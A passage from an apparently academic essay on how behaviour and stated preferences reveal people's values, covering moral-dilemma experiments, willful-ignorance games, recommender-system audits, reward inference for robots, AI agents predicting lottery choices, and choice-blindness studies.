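In the real version, 16 per cent of students let the five mice take the shock, compared with 34 per cent in the written version. The students behaved better than the written answers suggest if acts are judged by their consequences, but worse if it is wrong to harm one to save others. Observers therefore need a moral view of their own before they can call the conduct a lapse.

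On average, the students thought it slightly more likely than not that there would be no shock, but excluding the 12 who were certain of this did not change the results. The students also had to decide within a time limit, with the experimenter in the room.

Bostyn et al. also tested whether people's moral views predict their conduct. One to two weeks before facing the mice, the students had read ten dilemmas and rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several. These ratings predicted the answers of students who only imagined the mice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relation). For students who faced the mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Bostyn et al. conclude that hypothetical dilemmas do little to predict behaviour.

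That conclusion is too strong. Only about 30 of the 192 students did not press the button, so the estimate is imprecise. Its 95 per cent range, about 0.7 to 2.7, includes 2.14, so the data do not show that the ratings predicted conduct any worse than they predicted written answers. Bialek et al. (2019) also reject the view that such dilemmas reveal little about real decisions. Students whose ratings showed more approval of sacrificing one for many did press the button sooner, doubt their decision less and feel less uncomfortable about it.

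The students' choices do not reveal their reasons. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique of research on moral dilemmas, objects to labelling a response by the kind of reasoning that supposedly produced it. Someone who cares only about consequences may still do nothing by mistake, just as a Boltzmann chooser sometimes takes the worse option. Some of the students who did not press the button may have objected to harming the single mouse, and others may have frozen.

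Moral judgements can themselves change when a choice becomes real. Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that earlier studies had compared real and hypothetical choices. In one of these, *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), people judged whether someone in a small game show should press a button. When the researchers staged the show, more people thought a player should press it than thought an audience member should. When they only described the show, more people thought an audience member should. So if a person's conduct differs from her written answers, an observer can't assume that the answers state fixed standards that she failed to meet.

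### Choosing not to know

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) compared two kinds of conduct. A player's choice between options A and B determined her own payment and that of an anonymous second person.

| Option | Player | Other person, conflict game | Other person, harmony game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the basic experiment, everyone knew that they were in the conflict game, and 74 per cent of players chose B, giving up one dollar so that the other person got four more. In another version, chance had decided which of the two games applied. Players saw their own payments and could click a button, at no cost, to see the other person's. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 per cent of players never did so. Among those who were in the conflict game, only 37 per cent chose B.

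This result contradicts a simple account of why people choose fairly. Suppose a player values each dollar the other person gets as much as w dollars of her own. In the conflict game she prefers B if

5 + 5w > 6 + w,

which means that w is above ¼. If she doesn't know which game she is in but clicks, she will choose B in the conflict game and A in the harmony game. That is worth 5.5 + 5w to her on average. If she doesn't click and takes A, the average is 6 + 3w. Clicking is better if

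5.5 + 5w > 6 + 3w,

which again means that w is above ¼. So everyone who would choose B out of concern for the other person's money should also click, and the share of fair choices should have stayed at 74 per cent. Instead, it halved.

A program that learned only from the basic experiment would therefore overestimate how much players care about what the other person gets. A modeller could correct this by adding a penalty, g, that a player feels only when she knowingly takes the extra dollar at the other's expense. With w = 0 and g = 1.5, she chooses B when informed, because g outweighs the extra dollar. But she prefers not to be informed, since clicking gives her 5.5 on average and ignorance gives her 6. This fits what players did, but g could be guilt at breaking her own standard or fear of what others would think.

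Players might also not have clicked because they were lazy or preferred to leave things as they were. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these explanations by making players open one of two folders, one that revealed the other person's payments and one that didn't. Neither the experimenters nor the recipients could find out who had chosen what. Fair choices fell from 78 to 22 per cent. But this replication is weak evidence on its own, because it involved only 54 students, half of them recipients, and the percentages match a fall from seven fair choices out of nine to two out of nine.

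Later research confirms the effect but suggests it is smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 people, found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. This lowered altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the drop that Dana and colleagues observed. In the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua combined, 45 per cent of participants stayed ignorant, but the rate ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. They also list null results from Norwegian samples, donation experiments and settings that involved trust.

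Small changes in an experiment's design can greatly affect how often players stay ignorant. In one experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, ignorance fell sharply when players had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it. Grossman and Hua think inattention and limited reasoning may explain a sizeable part of the ignorance. But inattention can't explain all of it, because players readily click to see the information when ignorance wouldn't help them excuse a selfish choice.

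The stakes in most of these games are small. People who easily give up one dollar might not give up a month's rent, and people who skip a click might not ignore a warning about their own child. Many participants are students, although researchers have found the same avoidance in online samples. All participants know they are in an experiment. FeldmanHall and colleagues found no clear link between how closely people felt watched and how much they kept, but only 15 people answered that question. If being watched makes people behave better, their conduct outside experiments probably falls further short of what they say.

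### Three readings of a gap

When someone's words and conduct differ, an observer can read the difference in at least three ways:

- Her deed shows what she values, and her words show what she would like to believe about herself or have others believe.
- Her words show what she values, and her deed is a lapse, for example through weakness of will.
- Her words show what she judges to be right, her deed shows what moved her most at the time, and neither corrects the other.

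Suppose the smoker says it is wrong to smoke beside the cot, and then does it. If she feels guilty even when nobody could have known, she probably holds the standard and failed to meet it. If her discomfort disappears once she learns that nobody noticed, she was more likely worried about her reputation, and what she did is better evidence of her values than what she said.

Hiding the ash from her family is weaker evidence, because it shows only that she expects them to disapprove. Avoiding the facts herself, perhaps by throwing away an unread leaflet on smoke and infants, suggests that she accepts the standard at least in part, since the leaflet would hardly trouble her otherwise. If she would pay in advance for an alarm that goes off when anyone smokes near the cot, as some smokers sign deposit contracts, that would support the view that her smoking there was a lapse.

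She might also condemn a babysitter who smoked there. Condemning someone else requires no sacrifice from her, so an observer should compare her judgement of others with her judgement of herself. If she is equally hard on both, she probably holds the standard. If she excuses only herself, she may just want other people to follow it.

Evidence that words and deeds respond to different factors supports the last reading. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (2013) found such a difference without observing any deeds. Its 240 participants read dilemmas and said either whether an act was acceptable or whether they would do it. Closeness to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they called acceptable. A woman who would break a rule to protect her brother may still think the rule is right. FeldmanHall and colleagues also asked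 people what they would do, not what was right, so a wrong answer in their study shows a bad forecast but not necessarily hypocrisy.

### The players who did not look

In the experiment by Dana and colleagues, the choice people make when informed serves as the moral statement, because it shows the standard they follow when they can't avoid the issue. Staying ignorant and taking six dollars serves as the conduct. Dana and colleagues lean towards treating the conduct as the better guide to what people value. They argue that many people who give feel compelled by the situation and don't really value the outcome, and the calculation with w supports this. But this doesn't show that the players had no standard, because someone who cared only about her own money would take the six dollars either way and gain nothing from ignorance.

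Someone indifferent to the other person's income might still not click, because she has no use for the information. It would be much more revealing if people paid to stay ignorant. In the original experiment nobody did, because both choices were free. Grossman and Hua report that in some later studies people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money. Neither indifference nor a fixed concern for the other person's income would explain that, and the most likely explanation is that these people wanted an excuse.

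People who choose to stay ignorant may want an excuse for other people or for themselves. Regner (2016) cites several experiments in which many people opted out of a game about sharing money. In one, a player could leave with nine dollars instead of dividing ten, and the other person would never hear about the game. A player who cared only about her own money would have stayed and kept all ten, while one who also cared about the other person's income could have kept nine and given one. A player who left must therefore have wanted to avoid disappointing the other person or being judged by them. But Larson and Capra's players stayed ignorant even though nobody could identify them, which suggests that some people also want to avoid blaming themselves.

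A good way to test whether not looking is a lapse would be to ask players a day earlier whether they would commit to having the computer show them the other person's payments automatically. If most said yes but did not click to see them when left to themselves, they would resemble a smoker who asks a friend to keep her cigarettes. Grossman and Hua mention people who avoid information about payments to commit themselves to being generous, but such cases are rare and often disappear when the set-up changes slightly.

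People's judgements of one another point towards the third reading. Grossman and Hua cite evidence that ignorance can protect a selfish player from blame. Players who don't look may be following a standard that many others share, under which knowingly taking the dollar is worse than taking it blindly. This agreement doesn't make ignorance a good excuse. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* observes that people can maintain biased beliefs much more easily when their peers share them. Parents in 1950, for example, could have reassured one another about smoking near their babies.

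Many of the players who avoided learning how their choice affected the other person seem to have had a standard against knowingly taking money at someone else's expense, or at least wanted to be seen to have one, while caring much less about what the other person received. This makes it hard to decide how to help them. Suppose an assistant has a sensor that could tell the smoker whether smoke from the kitchen reaches the cot. She leaves it switched off, but she would go outside if she saw a bad reading. The assistant has a reason to switch the sensor on, because she would act on the reading, and a reason to leave it off, because she avoids seeing it. Watching her for longer would confirm both tendencies without showing which one the assistant should respect.

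## Evidence from online platforms

Recommender systems choose many of the posts, videos and products that billions of people see online, by inferring what each person wants from what they do. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), researchers mostly evaluate these systems with measures such as the click rate, which assume that behaviour accurately shows whether users are satisfied. Researchers can test that assumption by asking users about their own feeds.

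### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy. Its mistakes come from observing only their behaviour, not from greed. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and may refill it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

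Suppose the smoker opens a video app on her balcony. For each video she watches, she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. While she is interested, each video is worth v to her reflective self, and after each one she stays interested with probability q. Once she loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to her. She may keep watching anyway, because each video has a probability p of hooking her impulsive self, and then the next one starts before she has considered leaving. When a video doesn't hook her, her reflective self decides whether to stay. Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and correctly foresees how her impulsive self will behave.

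On average she watches 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants and then p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. So

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The table shows the effects of two different changes the platform could make to its feed when v = 6 and W = 1.

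| Feed | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 49 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen her average session from 3 videos to 11. The more interesting feed makes her much better off, while the more moreish feed removes nearly all the benefit she used to get. A platform that measured only session length would consider the two changes equally successful. Recording more sessions would not distinguish them, because swapping p and q leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. The same problem arose with the smoker, where an observer could infer the product of β and the reward gap from the cigarettes smoked, but neither factor on its own.

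If the platform kept raising p, her average session would grow to 12 videos as p approached 0.91, where her net benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point she would stop using the app. The feed would appear to the platform to be improving until one of its heaviest users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think she resembles people who announce that they are deleting an account they use constantly.

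Longer sessions can also be a misleading sign of how well users are served, even when nobody is acting on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch ten instructional videos because no single one is good enough. She wants to keep watching, but one clear video would have served her better.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, so their model gives no weight to pleasure that only the impulsive self feels. This is a normative assumption, and anyone who doubts that people have a consistent inner chooser will doubt it too. It seems reasonable for someone who regrets how she spent her evening, but less so for someone who enjoys silly videos and merely thinks she ought to prefer documentaries.

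### Telling the two selves apart

Other observations, such as whether people come back, can distinguish the more interesting feed from the more moreish one, provided the model is roughly right. Suppose another user's time is worth 1.2 per video instead of 1. Her net benefit is 8.4 on the original feed, 46.8 on the more interesting one and −1.2 on the more moreish one, so she would stop using the last. If sessions get longer while people whose time is worth more stop coming back, the feed has probably become more moreish.

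A platform could also insert a pause before a video chosen at random from all those the smoker watches. Suppose the pause always gives control to her reflective self. She would then leave the moreish feed nine times in eleven, because nine of every eleven videos there are unwanted, and the interesting feed only once in eleven.

Surveys after each session would also help. On the moreish feed, the smoker benefits most from sessions of four videos, which leave her about 7 better off on average, while a session of 20 leaves her 6.5 worse off. On the interesting feed, a session of 20 leaves her 92.5 better off. If users were less satisfied after the longest sessions than after shorter ones, a platform would therefore have reason to suspect that its content was moreish. This would take far fewer survey answers than ranking every video by satisfaction.

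All of these tests depend on assumptions about people. A user may leave at a pause because the pause annoyed her, or stop visiting because her friends have moved to another app. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that to draw conclusions from a design change such as a pause, a designer needs some prior idea of how it affects users, which the data alone cannot provide. The tests are still a clear improvement on measuring time spent, because someone who wants to use a feed should respond differently from someone who struggles to stop.

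### An audit of Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter showed people with what those people said they wanted, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether the user would engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. The researchers also collected a chronological timeline of the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

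Participants then saw all the tweets from both timelines mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions it expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

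The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings varied within the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
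| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The engagement timeline was angrier and more hostile than the chronological one, and people wanted its political tweets less. Yet in Twitter's own randomised tests, engagement ranking had made people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted. For tweets in general, though, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. It also made them feel a little happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

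Milli and colleagues did not record which tweets their participants clicked on. They used the engagement timeline as a proxy for behaviour, and that timeline depends on Twitter's predictions of what users will engage with, so some of the gap may come from bad predictions rather than a conflict within the user. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating about twenty tweets in detail is different from scrolling past them.

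In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third timeline from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This stated-preference timeline was bound to do well on what people said they wanted, because it was built from those answers. It also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement timeline, and more happiness. It was less partisan and less hostile too.

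The details of the stated-preference timeline suggest that people are not more tolerant on reflection than when they scroll. The timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level.

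This may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. The result may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, who found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. But the audit is a good reason not to assume that every bias is an impulse that reflection would correct, since some people may dislike hearing from their opponents just as much after thinking about it.

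The survey asked people what they wanted to see, not what they thought they ought to see. A user who believes that a responsible citizen should listen to both sides might still answer that she doesn't want to. A feed built from her answers would then reflect her taste rather than her ethical value. Milli and colleagues also tried a version that added a standard the users' answers had not supplied. When users wanted two tweets equally, it favoured the one less hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

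### Young adults and the quality of news

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked young Americans to explain such gaps themselves. Participants aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as outlets with poor reliability ratings, conspiracy pages and extremely partisan sites. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed.

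Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with them significantly more. The researchers wanted to study how people make sense of a gap between the two, so they excluded four people who showed none. The final sample of 20 therefore cannot show how common such gaps are. The tasks also encouraged a difference, since one called for quick reactions and the other for deliberation about an ideal. This helps reveal what people say when they have time to think, but it doesn't show that their slower answers are more sincere.

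In interviews, participants arranged posts into an ideal feed for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed ranked by number of reactions did. On average, a random selection of posts resembled the reaction-ranked feed more closely than the participants' feeds did.

Participants mostly blamed the gap on the platforms. They thought that controversial posts attract reactions whether or not people approve of them, that platforms earn money from attention, and that the most opinionated users react most often and so have too much influence on the ranking. One had liked a single conspiracy post and then received many similar ones. These explanations are plausible, and the two-selves model supports the idea that people can react to a post without wanting more like it. But people don't always know why they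 did something, and blaming an algorithm is more comfortable than blaming oneself. The mock feed also had no algorithm that learned from participants, so commercial ranking can't directly explain what they clicked on during that minute.

Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the reaction-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, taking the point of view of a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, as the other 16 participants did, but couldn't tell which sources were reliable. An observer who saw only the finished feeds might wrongly conclude that all four valued controversy.

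The interviews were closer to a study of ethics than most research on platforms, which measures what people enjoy or what benefits them. Arranging a feed for somebody else raises the question of what one ought to show people. One participant hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to stir up hatred between the parties, weighing honesty against harm. Others wanted an imaginary user to see opposing views so that he wouldn't assume his own side could do no wrong. These are moral considerations, but Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia learned about them from what participants said as they worked, since the order of the posts would not have revealed them.

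### Does satisfying preferences justify a feed?

Designers often defend recommender systems by saying that the systems estimate people's preferences and help satisfy them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that this defence is flawed. It assumes that a system is justified if it makes people better off, and that people are better off when they get what they prefer. But they say that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and relies on economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since undermined. They therefore question whether these systems have any real information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

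The smoker watches eleven videos on her balcony that evening. To defend the app as good for her, its designers must infer that she preferred watching them to leaving, and that getting what she preferred made her better off. On the moreish feed, the first inference is wrong for nine of the videos. The second can also be wrong, for example if she eagerly watches a video that recommends a useless cure for her cough.

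Economists reply that the alternatives to revealed preference may be worse. What people say they want often fails to predict what they do, and they may give answers they think the questioner would like. Someone who asks for documentaries but never watches them gains little from a feed full of them. Users can also leave, and many return every day. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to return, so regular visits are evidence that a user benefits overall.

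Platforms can argue that they don't rely on clicks alone. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already use survey answers to rank content, and that doing so can make users more likely to stay. If so, a platform that wants to keep its users has some commercial reason to consider what they say they want.

The model supports this reply if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is then nearly best for users. For example, if every video is worth 6 to the smoker while she is interested, her time is worth 1, and no video has more than a one-in-ten chance of hooking her, then the feed with the longest sessions leaves her worse off than the best feed by at most about 0.7, a ninth of the value of one wanted video.

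The reply works for many everyday uses. A system that helps someone find a film or a pair of boots can be more useful than a random list without a complete theory of welfare. But the reply doesn't justify recommender systems in general, because we cannot tell from clicks whether the content meets the proof's conditions. The Twitter audit suggests that political tweets may not meet them. Regular visits are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a person may return because her friends are there, even though she would be happier if they all left together. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier.

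Khosrowi and Beck's objection is about welfare, but a feed that improves a user's welfare can still be morally wrong, for example if she enjoys videos that humiliate strangers and the feed therefore recommends them.

### Data from a system that shapes its users

Platforms record behaviour that is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. People use their own accounts, read about quarrels that matter to them and return for years, so an observer can see habits form and heavy users quit. Laboratory studies that compare what people say with what they do often question one group and observe another, whereas researchers auditing a platform can ask people about their own feeds. Platforms can also run randomised tests on millions of users, enough to detect small effects. Outside researchers usually have to rely on more limited evidence. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found a link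 between engagement and posts about political opponents on two large platforms, but its data were correlational and could not show which users were responsible.

Online platforms influence the behaviour they record. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes how difficult it is to separate the effects of a recommender from those of its users. Some of this influence is easy to correct for. Suppose a user clicks on half the gardening posts she sees and half the political quarrels. If the platform shows her ten quarrels and two gardening posts, she will click on five quarrels and one gardening post. Counting clicks would suggest that she likes quarrels five times as much as gardening, but dividing clicks by the number of posts shown gives the same rate for both.

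Dividing clicks by posts shown no longer works if the feed changes a user's tastes. Suppose that after a year of being shown quarrels, she clicks on eight in ten of them and still on half the gardening posts. Her click rates would correctly show that she now prefers quarrels, but not whether she discovered a real interest or acquired a habit she would have refused if asked beforehand. The platform could measure her present tastes fairly by showing her posts at random for a week, but this would not recover her earlier ones.

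Ranking also affects the behaviour of the people who write posts. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that the ranking cut the visibility of tweets that ended up with no likes by about 88 per cent. Those tweets may have been dull, or they may have had no likes because few people saw them. Writers who notice what gets attention may then produce more of it, which changes what everyone can choose from.

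This influence affects even the chronological timeline that Milli and colleagues used as a baseline. The timeline showed only posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow, but they had discovered some of those accounts through the algorithm. The audit may therefore understate how much the algorithm has changed what people read. But short-term effects may also fade. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months.

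Platforms can influence the behaviour they record, so their records are better evidence of how people behave under that influence than of what they wanted before. If a platform helped to create a habit, the habit does not prove that the platform was only giving people what they wanted.

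## What people say as evidence alongside what they do

Speech is a kind of behaviour, so asking someone what she wants does not avoid the problem of inferring it from what she does. If an observer could simply believe a smoker who says she wants to quit, few doubts would remain. But her answers are part of her policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them as much as to her smoking.

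A smoker's words become evidence once an observer assumes something about how sincere she is and how well she knows herself. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she wants to smoke and that she wants to quit but gives in when cigarettes are at hand. Under either explanation, she smokes nine times in ten. He also thinks she would say "I want to quit" with probability 0.8 if she wanted to quit and 0.2 if she were content to smoke. When she says it, the odds that she means it become 4 to 1. But a contented smoker may say it to please her doctor or a disapproving family. If social pressure raises the 0.2 to 0.6, the odds are only 4 to 3.

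| Chance that a contented smoker says "I want to quit" | Odds that she wants to quit if she says it | Odds if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 0.6 | 4 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

A smoker who tells a disapproving doctor that she has no wish to quit is probably telling the truth, because it would be easier to say that she wants to. An observer therefore learns more from this answer than from hearing her say that she wants to quit.

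It is hard to know where the observer should get these probabilities. He can check some of what she says. If she claims to have smoked five cigarettes yesterday, a cotinine test might show that she tends to understate. No similar test exists for a claim about wanting to quit, so he would have to assume that people who are honest about how much they smoke are also honest about wanting to stop. That is a fairly mild assumption, and people rely on something like it whenever they talk to one another. It lets him use her words to distinguish what she wants from what she thinks is right, which he can't do from her smoking alone, because she can say both that she wants to smoke beside the cot and that it would be wrong.

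### Words and deeds in one calculation

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a general way to combine statements with actions. They treat each thing a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never consciously listed them. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, and someone who gives an instruction could have given a different one. To interpret the choice, a program needs the set of options and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour. Switching the robot off, for example, translates into whatever it had done so far, followed by standing still. The Boltzmann rule then uses the rewards of these behaviours to calculate how likely the person was to choose each option.

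An instruction usually fits many behaviours, so the program averages their rewards. "Do not go into the water" fits a robot that never moves, but a person who wanted the robot to stay put would probably have said that instead. The rule accounts for this because the probability of what she said depends on what else she could have said.

To combine several choices, c₁ to cₙ, as evidence about a reward function r, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

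P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r).

Each kind of evidence has its own β, so a program can give more weight to instructions than to actions, or the reverse, and this can decide the outcome. Suppose the program considers only two possibilities, that smoking is worth 2.2 more to the smoker than abstaining, or 2.2 less. With β = 1 for her actions, each cigarette multiplies the odds that she wants to smoke by nine, and each evening without one divides them by nine. If the odds start even and she has one cigarette on nine evenings out of ten, they end at 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. She then asks the program to keep cigarettes away from her, when she could have asked it to leave them where they are. With β = 1 for her words as well, this request divides the odds by nine, which makes almost no difference. The request would need a β of 8 to balance the ten evenings, and a β of 80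 to balance a hundred evenings at the same rate.

Her actions outweigh her request here because there are more of them and because the program assumes that she tends to do what she wants. If it also allowed for the possibility that she wants to quit but gives in when cigarettes are at hand, the evenings would provide no evidence either way, as in the first calculation, and her request would determine the result. Adding testimony to a model therefore doesn't correct a mistaken assumption about her planner. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

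The multiplication is also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is known. If the smoker tells her doctor, her sister and her husband that she wants to quit, and each statement is four times as likely from someone who means it as from someone who doesn't, the odds become 64 to 1. But if she says it to all three out of the same embarrassment, the second and third statements add almost nothing to the first, and the odds should stay near 4 to 1.

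Jeon and colleagues point out that how a person chooses to communicate is also informative. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to just correct it. Similarly, a smoker who says she would like to quit, but doesn't hand over her cigarettes when she could, may want to quit less than her words suggest.

The method of translating statements into behaviour has more trouble with moral statements. "Keep me from smoking by the cot" translates easily into behaviour that an assistant could carry out. "It is wrong to smoke by the cot" would most naturally translate into the same behaviour, so the program would record both as a preference for smoke-free evenings in the baby's room and lose the smoker's distinction between what she wants and what she thinks is right.

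### Thirteen choices against a written instruction

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people communicate their preferences to an AI system better by making choices or by describing those preferences. Each of the 267 subjects chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still in view, they wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. One decision, either a subject's own or an agent's, determined a cash bonus, so subjects had a reason to write the instruction carefully.

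Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each subject, both running on the language model Claude Opus 4.5. The agent given the 13 earlier choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of the later ones, and the agent given the written instruction predicted 71 per cent. An agent with no information about the subject predicted 65 per cent. Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instruction if they came from the harder problems or from problems designed to reveal common departures from standard theory, but not if they were easy choices, which nearly everyone makes the same way.

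The difference is statistically clear but small, at less than half a choice in thirteen. The choices added nine points over the agent given no information and the instructions added six, so a few sentences of instruction produced about two thirds of the improvement that the choices did.

Better-written instructions can close nearly all of the gap between what subjects' own instructions and their choices reveal about their preferences. When Claude wrote the instruction from a subject's 13 choices, an agent given only that text predicted 73 per cent of the later choices. Ellis and Huang conclude that the gap largely reflects people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. However, the AI-written instructions were more than six times as long as the human ones, and those written by another model, GPT-5.4, did no better than the subjects' own.

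People were also not good at judging which method suited them. Each subject picked one of the two agents to act for her. Among those for whom the agents differed in accuracy, 56 per cent picked the better one, which is not significantly more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The experiment could have missed a slight ability to tell the agents apart, but not a strong one.

All these percentages measure success at predicting later choices. That is a sensible standard for lotteries, where few people are ashamed of what they choose, but a bad one for the smoker. An agent that saw her record would always predict that she smokes, and would be right nine times in ten. An agent that saw only "I want to quit" would always predict that she abstains, and would be right one time in ten. Predictions from her behaviour would score 80 points higher, but the scores wouldn't show whether she endorses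 smoking or quitting. Ellis and Huang acknowledge in their conclusion that a person's true preferences may be unclear when present bias or the wish to look good makes her words differ from her choices.

The same problem may affect part of their own data. Some subjects preferred a sure prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but preferred a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. Expected utility theory forbids this switch, a version of the Allais paradox, because both chances have been divided by four. Subjects who showed more such patterns were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But some of them may have described a rule they would defend on reflection and then failed to follow it. The experiment would count that as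 poor communication, although their instructions might be a better guide than their choices to what they endorse.

Ellis and Huang also gave agents both a person's choices and her instruction. When the two pointed to different predictions, Claude followed the instruction 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49 per cent of the time. So if a person delegates to such an agent, how it weighs what she says against what she does depends on which company's model she uses.

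The experiment concerned attitudes to risk, so it offers no direct evidence about moral views. People have more practice discussing right and wrong than describing how they choose between lotteries, so their moral statements might be more informative. But they also have more reason to present themselves favourably when the subject is morality.

### Defending a view one did not express

Sincere people can still be wrong about themselves. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a conjuring trick to test how firmly people hold the moral views they report. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements on current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers had lightly glued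 a slip of paper with some of the statements over the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed versions of those statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that they should be allowed to.

The experimenters then asked each participant to read three answers aloud and explain them. They had reversed two of the three. Participants accepted slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent accepted at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

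Indifference doesn't explain well why people missed the reversals. Hall and colleagues left out neutral ratings, and most of the ratings that people failed to correct were well away from the middle of the scale. People corrected extreme ratings more often, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than others. Politically active people noticed more reversals when the statements concerned current controversies, which suggests that having argued about an issue helps people notice when their answer has been changed.

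Some participants may have trusted the form more than their memory, or thought it rude to object. To make corrections easier, the experimenters promised not to judge anyone's answers. They also counted any doubts that people reported after learning of the trick as corrections. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated this phenomenon, called choice blindness, in a variety of domains beyond moral surveys, and that people can even come to like the option that the experimenter swapped in.

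The result casts more doubt on people's explanations than on their original answers. People corrected nearly half of the reversals, which would be surprising if their first ratings had meant nothing. But suppose someone agrees with an interviewer's summary of what she said, and defends it. If she would always accept a correct summary and would accept a reversed one about half the time, her agreement only doubles the odds that the summary was correct. This matters for methods in which a chatbot interviews people and then writes down their values for them to approve.

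### The moral graph

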